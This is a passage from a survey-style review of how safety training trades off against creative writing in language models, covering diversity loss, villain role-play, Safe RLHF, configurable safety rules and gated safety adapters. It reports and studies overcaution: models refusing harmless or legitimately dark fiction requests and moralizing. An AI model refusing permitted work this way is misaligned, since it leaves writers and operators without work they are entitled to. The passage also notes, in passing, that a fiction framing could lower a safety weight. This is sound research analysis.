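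Among the experiments described so far, the most direct safety test is the set of jailbreak prompts that Guo and colleagues used for Controllable Preference Optimization, though GPT-4 did the grading. Karouzos and Aletras measured harmlessness with learned scorers, and they recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deploying such a model. Those tests should include harmless questions like the one about yogurt, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous questions.

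## Creative writing measured against other training goals

A setting that trades creativity against safety is useful only if the two conflict, and none of the scores described so far can show whether they do. They need not conflict, since most stories contain nothing dangerous and a model that avoided only the dangerous ones could still write a huge range of others. But safety training might make a model's writing less varied, less original or less convincing, and researchers have used the word "creativity" for each of these qualities.

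### Variety, novelty and quality

Suppose a writer asks a model for twenty stories about a lighthouse. *Variety* is how much the stories differ from one another. *Novelty* is how far a single story departs from what people usually write about lighthouses. *Quality* is how good readers think the writing is. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, the twenty stories might differ in every detail and all be clichés, or the model might write the same startling story twenty times.

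*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored 17 models separately on quality, novelty and variety, using eight tasks that ranged from fiction to coding. Models that did well on one measure of variety tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of quality. Novelty scores were less consistent. For example, models that wrote more surprising stories were slightly less likely to find unconventional solutions to coding problems (a correlation of −0.25). Hou and colleagues point out that novelty has to be measured against something, such as published text or known solutions, and each choice gives a different ranking.

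*Creative Priming* (2026) calls an answer creative if it is both good and unlike the model's own past answers, which avoids having to check whether anyone has had the idea before. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, also requires variety across a model's answers, since a model that produces one striking idea is of limited use for creative work if it can't produce others.

### Variety before and after alignment

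Most of the evidence concerns variety, because a program can measure it without judging the quality of the writing. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an early and influential study, compared two versions of Llama-2-7B. The base model had only learned to continue text, while Meta's chat model had also gone through *alignment*, the training that fits a model to human preferences.

The base model and the chat model each invented 100 customers for a coffee machine. The base model's customers covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's customers covered six personality types and were all between 28 and 35. Mohammadi then had each model complete the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between completions, based on the words they shared, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model.

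A third test measured entropy, or how evenly probability is spread, across the five most probable tokens at each step of a story about a startup's chief executive. Entropy averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens, respectively.

These differences are large, but they can't be attributed to safety. Meta trained the chat model on example conversations and then on a reward that combined helpfulness with safety, and Mohammadi had no version trained with only one of these components. The tests also didn't measure quality, so a model that produced random words would have scored as very creative.

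A reward for helpfulness or polish narrows a model's range just as a safety reward does, because any reward makes higher-scoring responses more probable at the expense of the rest. If two stories start out equally likely and one scores 0.3 higher, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$ makes the higher-scoring story about 20 times as likely as the other.

An ideal safety reward would reduce variety less. If every harmless story got the same score, training would make harmful stories rarer and leave the relative probabilities of the harmless ones unchanged. But real harmlessness scorers give some harmless answers higher scores than others, as the yogurt refusals show, so they can reduce variety among answers that were already safe.

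Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) come closer to a controlled comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started every run from the same version of LLaMA-7B, which had already learned to follow ordinary instructions. They then trained it further on about 9,700 examples of instruction following and 10,800 of safety. The methods they used included KTO, which trains on answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary imitation.

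The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered, on two sets of prompts it hadn't trained on. The last column compares how much 16 answers to the same ordinary prompt vary in meaning.

| Training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1% | 91.3% | – |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | Lower |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | Lower |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | Lower |
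| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | Not lower |

ORPO was the least safe of the four methods and the only one that didn't reduce variety. This could reflect a trade-off between safety and variety, or ORPO may preserve variety because it keeps imitating examples throughout training. All four methods used the same mixture of data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the safety examples. The other three methods reduced variety only modestly, and all four scored about the same when Janiak and colleagues averaged this measure with two others.

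They also varied the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model choose less likely tokens more often as it is raised. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 made every model's answers much more varied, while the share of BeaverTails requests that the DPO model answered fell from 12.6 to 11.0 percent. At least on this small model, an operator could get more variety at inference time without giving up safety. But raising the temperature can't make a dull idea original or restore a kind of story that a model has lost altogether.

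More capable models also tend to produce less varied output. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports correlations of −0.59 and −0.32 between two benchmarks of output variety and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models usually get more training of every kind, which is another reason not to attribute the whole decline to safety training.

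### Losing the ability to take the other side

A repetitive model is less of a problem if it can still write something different when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability after training. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to prefer one side, then asked them new questions with and without an instruction to take the other side.

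With supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side, even on topics absent from the training data. DPO and reward-based training had both effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models worse at following those instructions. In free-form answers, the ability to take the other side when instructed lasted longer but also declined.

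The models usually failed because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and rarely because they were refusing. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama model only to identify which answer expressed which view. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, while the model mostly kept its trained preference when given no instruction. The recognition questions used nearly the same wording as the steering instructions, which may account for part of the recovery.

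This experiment involved neither creativity nor safety, and its training signal was deliberately one-sided. But a safety reward that always preferred the gentler version of a scene would also be one-sided, and might leave a model unable to write the harsher version on request. Training a conditioned policy across weight vectors should help protect that ability, because each version earns the higher reward at some settings. It can't protect an ability the starting model has already lost, which may be why Zhong and colleagues found safety-trained models hard to steer.

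Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep a model's default behaviour from collapsing into a single perspective. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes departures from it. For example, ordinary training might produce one perspective 98 percent of the time and another 2 percent, when the target is an even split. At a moderate penalty strength, the best policy's shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.98 × 0.5 and 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.7 and 0.1, so the rarer perspective appears 12.5 percent of the time. The relative probabilities of answers within each perspective don't change, so the model still favours the best-rated answers of each kind. In a preliminary test on a Llama model, the shares moved closer to the target. A developer could in principle use the same method to make sure a model still writes some bleak endings.

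### Dark but legitimate fiction

Writers noticed the effects of safety training early on. *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) quotes one writer's complaint that "every story ends with a moralizing conclusion" and reports that models refused some requests involving dark themes.

Later work shows how safety training alone can cause such refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes models trained only on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, resisted more than 90 percent of harmful prompts after this training, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20 percent. Unlike the comparisons of aligned and base models, this training setup isolates the effect of the safety data.

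*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the side effect to the cues that a model learns to associate with refusing. Harmful requests contain plenty of innocent wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that too. A crime novelist's request would share many cues with a real request for help with a crime, so the side effect should be especially common with fiction, although neither experiment tested this.

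A model may also agree to write a villain but do it badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models and model variants to play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model judged how well each performance fitted the character, deducting points for every lapse. The average scores were 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists.

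In one scene, two scheming rulers test each other's defences. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with threats and shoving. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceit more than it discourages aggression. That is possible, but a subtle manipulator is also harder to write than an angry one, for people as well as models.

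The rankings also don't establish that safety training makes models worse at writing villains. Yi and colleagues emphasize that the Claude models, known for strong safety training, did much worse on villains than in general conversation. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had lower villain scores than any Claude model. From flawed heroes to egoists, scores fell by 0.65 for Qwen3-Max, 0.56 for Grok 4 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yi and colleagues didn't measure any model's safety or compare versions of the same model with more and less safety training. Their results show that these models wrote villains less faithfully than heroes, and safety training is one plausible cause.

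### The missing direct test

A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that trains or steers one model on a creativity reward and a safety reward together, and none that tracks refusals of legitimate dark fiction as the weight on safety changes. Tests of steerable safety usually weigh it against helpfulness, as in *PARM* (2025) and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). Some, including those of RiC and multi-objective decoding, add humour, which is a poor stand-in for creativity.

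SteerLM's prompts have included both creativity and toxicity settings since 2023, but Dong and colleagues tested only toxicity and humour, one at a time. They had the model answer the opening messages from 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad replies, using four toxicity settings. An automated toxicity score rose steadily from 0.063 at a setting of 0 to 0.104 at a setting of 9. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a humour setting of 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

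Both controls worked, but the tests don't show whether funnier answers were also more toxic, or whether a low toxicity setting made stories duller. Dong and colleagues could have found out by varying two settings together. NVIDIA's follow-up, *HelpSteer* (2023), kept the creativity, humour and toxicity labels in training but set all three to 0 when the model answered.

### Creative writing against faithfulness

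Better-controlled experiments exist for goals other than safety. *RLMR* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained only to satisfy checkable constraints in its instructions. Its score for following instructions rose from 74.8 to 83.9 percent, while its score for writing quality fell from 6.14 to 5.73. Conversely, *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trains models to make creative associations, warns that rewarding variety can reduce precision and advises against using its models for medical or legal advice.

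The most informative comparison comes from Huawei. In October 2026, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained models to write well and to avoid *hallucinations*, which here means claims that a source document doesn't support. They trained Qwen3-4B on each goal alone and on both, so the effect of each reward is visible:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
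|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination reward only | **0.72%** | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | **43.35%** | 11.45% |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | **0.90%** | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | **12.35%** |

Training on either reward alone improved its own target and damaged the other. Yu and colleagues measured creative writing as judged quality on 250 writing prompts, and didn't measure variety. The two goals also applied to different tasks, so no task required a story that was both imaginative and faithful to a source. The conflict arises because the same parameters have to serve both goals, as they would in a model that must write convincing fiction about a poisoner and also refuse to help a user poison someone.

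Longer output may explain part of the conflict. The model trained only on writing produced increasingly long summaries, and a single unsupported claim makes a summary count as hallucinated. If the error rate per sentence stayed the same, summaries 3.7 times as long would account for the entire rise in the hallucination rate from 7.34 to 24.31 percent. When answering questions, the same model hallucinated slightly less than the starting model.

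HARPO combines the rewards with a gate instead of a weighted sum. A reward model marks any passages in a response that the source doesn't support, and the total is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+C & \text{if it marks nothing}\\[2pt] -\,\text{marked share of the text} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the writing reward, based on a comparison with a reference answer. Writing quality therefore counts only in responses that pass the check. The table compares this with two weighted sums, assuming that $C$ runs from 0 to 1 and that the reward model marks a tenth of each unfaithful response:

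| Response | Writing reward | Gated reward | Equal weights | 0.8 on writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and lively | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Faithful but plain | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Unfaithful but vivid | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Unfaithful and plain | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With a weight of 0.8 on writing, the vivid fabrication scores higher than the plain faithful response. This can't happen with the gate, or with equal weights, where a faithful response gets at least 0.5 and an unfaithful one always gets less. Equal weights differ from the gate in how they treat unfaithful responses. If every response in a group contains a hallucination, the weighted sum still encourages the better-written ones, while the gate encourages only those with less unsupported text.

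HARPO clearly did better than averaging the rewards on hard general prompts and on summaries, where it hallucinated in 9 of 831 cases, compared with 31 for averaging. It did worse on question answering by about three answers in 2,556, and its writing score was 1.3 points lower. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences that small mean little.

The gate may not be the main reason for the improvement on summaries. HARPO also changes the mix of training prompts over time, starting with 95 percent creative writing and ending with 5 percent. The order made a large difference:

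| Order of training prompts, with the gate | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.09% | 23.65% |
| Faithfulness first, then writing | 9.64% | 34.30% |
| Writing first, then faithfulness (HARPO) | 1.08% | 27.54% |

With prompts in random order, the gated reward did slightly worse than the plain average on summaries, question answering and writing. The task that came last had the stronger influence, so the schedule also affects the balance, but the operator can't change the schedule after training.

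Reducing hallucinations and improving writing can conflict when a model trains on only one of them. HARPO improved on the starting model in both for all five models tested, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, the share of hallucinated summaries fell from 4.93 to 1.56 percent, while the writing score rose from 33.76 to 41.43.

The hallucination rates are probably too low because the same reward model supplied the training signal and graded the final outputs. In a separate test against human annotations, it caught only 61 percent of the summaries that contained hallucinations. The writing scores have a similar weakness, since the reward model learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard, the benchmark also used for the writing test.

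Nobody seems to have tried the same gate with a harmlessness scorer, but it would have a clear advantage for creative writing. Every response that passed would get the same safety reward, so a refusal would get no extra reward for being rated safer than a harmless story, and the story would get more for its writing. But if the scorer mistook a grim but legitimate murder scene for a harmful one, the scene would get no reward for its writing, however good, and the model would learn to avoid such scenes.

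## Who sets the safety weight, and what limits it

Whoever controls a steerable model's settings also controls how safe its answers are. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that a LambdaMix user can lower the weight on harmlessness, which may lead to more harmful answers. They recommend testing the settings and restricting them where necessary.

The argument for letting users choose is that a single standard will be too strict for some of them and too loose for others. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) mentions game developers, whose violent dialogue would look alarming in any other setting, and managers of harassment training, who have to recognize discriminatory language. Laws also differ between countries. Most Western countries allow alcohol, while some others ban it.

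Too much caution also makes a model refuse harmless requests. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that the safety-trained model Beaver-7B refused 23.6 percent of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, while Alpaca-7B, the model it was trained from, refused 1.2 percent.

The argument against user control is that users' preferences are a poor guide to the right safety weight when the harm may fall on somebody else. If a user asks for more humour and gets a bad joke, the user is the one who has to put up with it, but a user who lowers the safety weight to get a stranger's home address benefits from the answer while the stranger bears the risk.

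Much of the fictional content a harmlessness scorer might penalize, such as a gruesome murder scene, affects only the reader, so there is a good case for letting the reader decide. But models like LambdaMix have one harmlessness weight for everything. A novelist who lowers it to get darker scenes also makes the model more likely to help with phishing.

### Weights and limits

Instead of weighing safety against creativity, a developer can set a minimum safety score and maximize creativity among the answers that reach it. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the minimum is 0:

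| Answer | Creativity | Safety | Weighted sum at equal weights | Reaches the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vivid but harmful | 9 | −2 | 3.5 | No |
| B, good and harmless | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | Yes |
| C, a refusal | 1 | 8 | **4.5** | Yes |

Equal weights select A, the harmful answer, over B, but they select C, the refusal, when it is available. The safety minimum selects B in both cases because it rules out A and doesn't reward C for being safer than necessary. HARPO's gated reward treats hallucinations in much the same way.

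Raising the safety weight doesn't solve the problem, because at any weight below 1, enough creativity can make up for harm. B outscores A once the safety weight exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. But at a weight of 0.6, an answer as harmful as A would still outscore B if its creativity score were above 9.5.

The provider could also fix a minimum safety score and let the user choose how to balance everything else. Someone still has to choose that minimum, and the limit's reliability depends on the scorer that checks it.

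### Limiting average harm

The best-known method of this kind is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From these judgments, one model learned a helpfulness reward $R$ and another learned a cost $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

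Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

The developer sets $d$, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. To train a model under this limit, they use a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

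$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\big)\Big\}$$

Training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier $\lambda$. The multiplier rises when the average cost is over the limit, which penalizes harm more, and falls when the cost is within the limit, which makes helpfulness count for relatively more. For a given $\lambda$, the model maximizes $R-\lambda C$, which is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum with a safety weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A multiplier of 1.5, for example, corresponds to a weight of 0.6. The developer specifies how much harm is acceptable on average, and training finds the weight that meets that limit.

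After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08 percent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 percent, according to crowdworkers' labels. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed multipliers, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one objective at the expense of the other. The middle values did better, but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations.

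In theory, some fixed weight should match the adaptive method's result. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from changing the multiplier during training, or a matching fixed weight may lie between the seven values tested.

A limit on the average safety score still permits individual harmful answers. Suppose the model can choose at random between A and B from the table, and its average safety score must be at least 0. The most creative policy then gives the harmful answer a third of the time, with an average safety score of exactly 0 and an average creativity of 6.3 instead of 5.

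Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that the same thing can happen across prompts, which they call "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the pair meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. Very cautious answers to harmless questions could therefore offset dangerous answers elsewhere.

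To fix this, Peng and colleagues replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks the limit. In one experiment, they started with a model that already met the ordinary limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit didn't make it safer, but training with the revised cost reduced the number of unsafe answers. They consider it extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to find a model that is safe on every answer, so they aim for nearly all.

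An average can also hide a weakness in one type of content. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) tested the models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF on 68 harmful prompts in each of 66 categories. Overall safety had improved, but some models still failed in particular categories, especially adult content. Only the second-round model was sufficiently safe in every category, and it was less helpful than the model that training started from.

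Tran and colleagues also found that safety training made words that lead to refusals more likely even when the prompt consisted of random tokens, so part of the model's caution did not depend on the request. Subtracting this bias during generation made the model more helpful without making it less safe.

Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that a trained model will stay within its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. In both methods, the developer sets the limit before training, without input from users. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost during generation. An approach like this could let an operator change the limit after training.

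### Rules written by an authorized customer

A single number can't specify which kinds of dark content a writer may have, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with written rules. One set, for a game company, allows graphic fights with blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs.

An authorized person at the customer company, such as a safety expert, writes the rules. The provider reviews them, changes them if necessary and puts them in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. The company's users get the model with those rules already in place. They never get direct access to the adjustable model, because a malicious user could give it harmful rules.

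To train such a model, Zhang and colleagues first sort training prompts by type of risk. They then generate many sets of rules and pairs of answers, use a language model to judge which answer fits the rules better, and train on these preferences.

The main measure gives each answer between 0 and 1 point for helpfulness, then makes the score negative if the answer breaks the rules. A refusal scores zero. This penalizes unnecessary refusals, but it also lets helpful answers that follow the rules offset answers that break them. A model whose answers are all equally helpful but break the rules half the time gets the same total as one that always refuses.

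Prompting alone was not enough. Adding instructions lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.281 to 0.251, and then adding five examples lowered it further to 0.222. Newer models may follow such rules better. The specially trained models did substantially better than the prompting methods, including on sets of rules they hadn't seen in training.

One test used the rules of a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. The rules forbid alcoholic drinks, and the prompt asked for a story about someone who opens a bar. A model given the rules and five examples wrote about cold beer and wine. The trained model wrote about a woman named Amira who serves juice, coffee and tea. This story kept the premise and changed only what the rules required, which is more useful to a publisher than a refusal.

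### A scorer that reads the rules

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes written rules along with a conversation and estimates how well the last answer follows them. When the rules change, the reward model can apply the new ones immediately, but a language model trained on its scores needs more training before its behaviour changes.

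The scorer learns from real conversations paired with many sets of rules. Some rules make an otherwise acceptable answer unsafe. Others come in stricter and looser versions, which teach the scorer to distinguish minor violations from serious ones. Jiang and colleagues keep a pair only if they are statistically confident that the stricter version flags more than 95 percent of the answers that the looser one flags.

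On Zhang and colleagues' test scenarios, the scorer achieved an F1 score of 0.946 out of 1, compared with 0.869 for the best rival. But the scorer doesn't depend entirely on the written rules. It flagged 84 percent of violating answers when a strict rule was in place, about 72 percent when the rule was deleted, and 13.5 percent when the rule was replaced with explicit permission. A customer who wants to allow something would therefore have to permit it explicitly, which seems a sensible default for safety.

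Jiang and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow several customers' rules, multiplying each answer's safety score by its helpfulness score to get the reward. The table compares their scorer with two others for the two customers closest to creative writing:

| Customer | Scorer used in training | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film production | Llama Guard 3 | 0.778 | 4.275 | 3.391 |
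| | Llama 3.1 8B | **0.866** | 3.493 | 3.113 |
| | Configurable scorer | 0.810 | **4.928** | **3.981** |
| Game development | Llama Guard 3 | 0.709 | 4.481 | 3.134 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | **0.869** | 3.590 | 3.096 |
| | Configurable scorer | 0.797 | **4.719** | **3.710** |

The configurable scorer produced the best combined scores, mainly by making the model more helpful. Using Llama 3.1 as the scorer produced safer models, so a customer who cares mostly about safety might reasonably prefer it. Written rules specify what is allowed, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness would justify an occasional violation. Jiang and colleagues didn't study whether a model could learn to exploit loopholes in the rules during longer training.

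### Weights chosen from the prompt

Software can also choose the weights for each request. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict from the prompt a weight vector, which users can replace with their own.

The network learns from answers that people preferred in existing datasets. For each of these, every reward model gives a score, and the target weight for objective $k$ is

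$$w_k=\frac{\exp(R_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(R_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. Suppose people preferred a story that scores 1.5 for creativity and 0.5 for safety. With $\tau=1$, the target weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With $\tau=0.5$, they are 0.88 and 0.12.

This approach assumes that people prefer an answer because it does well on whatever matters for that request. But a high score on an objective doesn't always mean that the objective mattered. A good answer about yogurt might score highly for harmlessness because the subject is harmless, and the network would then learn to give safety a high weight on the requests that least need it.

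Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either predicted weights or equal weights for every prompt. Predicted weights raised the model's win rate from 41.4 to 47.3 percent on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and from 44.2 to 63.5 percent on Arena-Hard. The four objectives were instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to choose a safety weight.

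The researchers also trained a steerable model on assistant conversations. With harmlessness and helpfulness weighted equally, it scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for RiC. This test shows that predicted weights can be useful in training, but not whether the network would choose a suitable balance for a real user, because the researchers supplied the weights.

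Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that using predicted weights brings a model closer to the best possible policy than using fixed weights, but it gives only a minimum distance from that policy for each method. Either method's actual distance could be much larger, so the theorem doesn't establish which comes closer.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the language model and training the weight predictor. The predictor proposes weights, the model writes answers using them, and the model then learns to imitate the 70 percent that score best. Next, the predictor learns to propose weights that make those answers more likely, while staying fairly close to weights calculated from the answers' reward scores.

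Using the calculated weights directly worked worse than choosing weights at random. This casts some doubt on the targets in *Preference Orchestrator*, although those targets came from answers that people preferred, while these weights came from the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues again supplied the weights in their final tests, so they didn't test the predictor's choices either.

When the safety weight is set automatically, it depends largely on the annotators and reward models behind the training data. This spares users a difficult choice but makes the choice harder to inspect. A user who describes a dangerous request as fiction might also get a lower safety weight without asking for one.

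### A safety adapter with a gate

*CLEAR* takes control of safety away from the user entirely. A small network, the *gate*, reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and estimates the risk as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. This number sets the strength of a safety adapter:

$$W=W_0+g\,\Delta W$$

Here $W_0$ is a frozen matrix in the original model and $\Delta W$ is the adapter's correction. The model is unchanged at $g=0$ and gets the full correction at $g=1$. The gate trains on about 260,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, with extra emphasis on harmless prompts that look dangerous and harmful prompts that look harmless. The adapter trains only on safe answers to unsafe prompts.

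The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second column is the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.25% | **2.8%** | **75.1%** |
| Full fine-tuning for safety | 2.00% | 10.8% | 66.3% |
| Safety adapter, always on | **0.00%** | 6.4% | 66.7% |
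| Safety adapter with gate | 0.50% | 4.8% | 73.5% |

The gate kept nearly all of the safety benefit and avoided most of the loss in maths. It still increased refusals of harmless prompts. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it doubled them from 4.8 to 9.6 percent, while the always-on adapter refused only 4.4 percent. The experiments didn't measure creative writing.

The method also depends on the gate to catch dangerous prompts, because any prompt it rates as safe bypasses the adapter. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, the chance that the gate would rate a random unsafe prompt as riskier than a random safe one rose from 78 percent with 0.5 billion parameters to 96 percent with seven billion. The gate decides only once, before the model starts writing, so a story that becomes dangerous halfway through gets no additional protection.

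A provider could in principle combine such a gate with a creativity setting, so that users control the style of ordinary stories and the provider decides when to apply the safety adapter. The experiments didn't test this combination.

### Filters, instructions and trained weights

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma look like safety weights, but they are separate filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Changing a filter's rules or threshold changes which answers get through, not how the language model writes. A filter can therefore block a dangerous scene but can't make the model write a safer one that is just as good.

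The choice of filter matters too. *CLEAR* reports that Meta's PromptGuard flagged nearly all prompts when used to separate harmful from harmless ones. The paper attributes this to the filter's purpose of detecting attempts to override a model's instructions.

A system prompt changes how an ordinary model writes, but unlike a conditioned policy, that model hasn't been trained to write at a given safety weight, such as 80 percent.

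According to Jiang and colleagues, some of them at Meta, developers usually change a model's safety standards by repeating the whole reward-based training, so they choose the balance before release. Zhang and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, propose a way for customers to change it afterwards. Jiang and colleagues leave evaluation in deployment to future work. Neither team presents a commercial product that lets customers set a trained safety weight.
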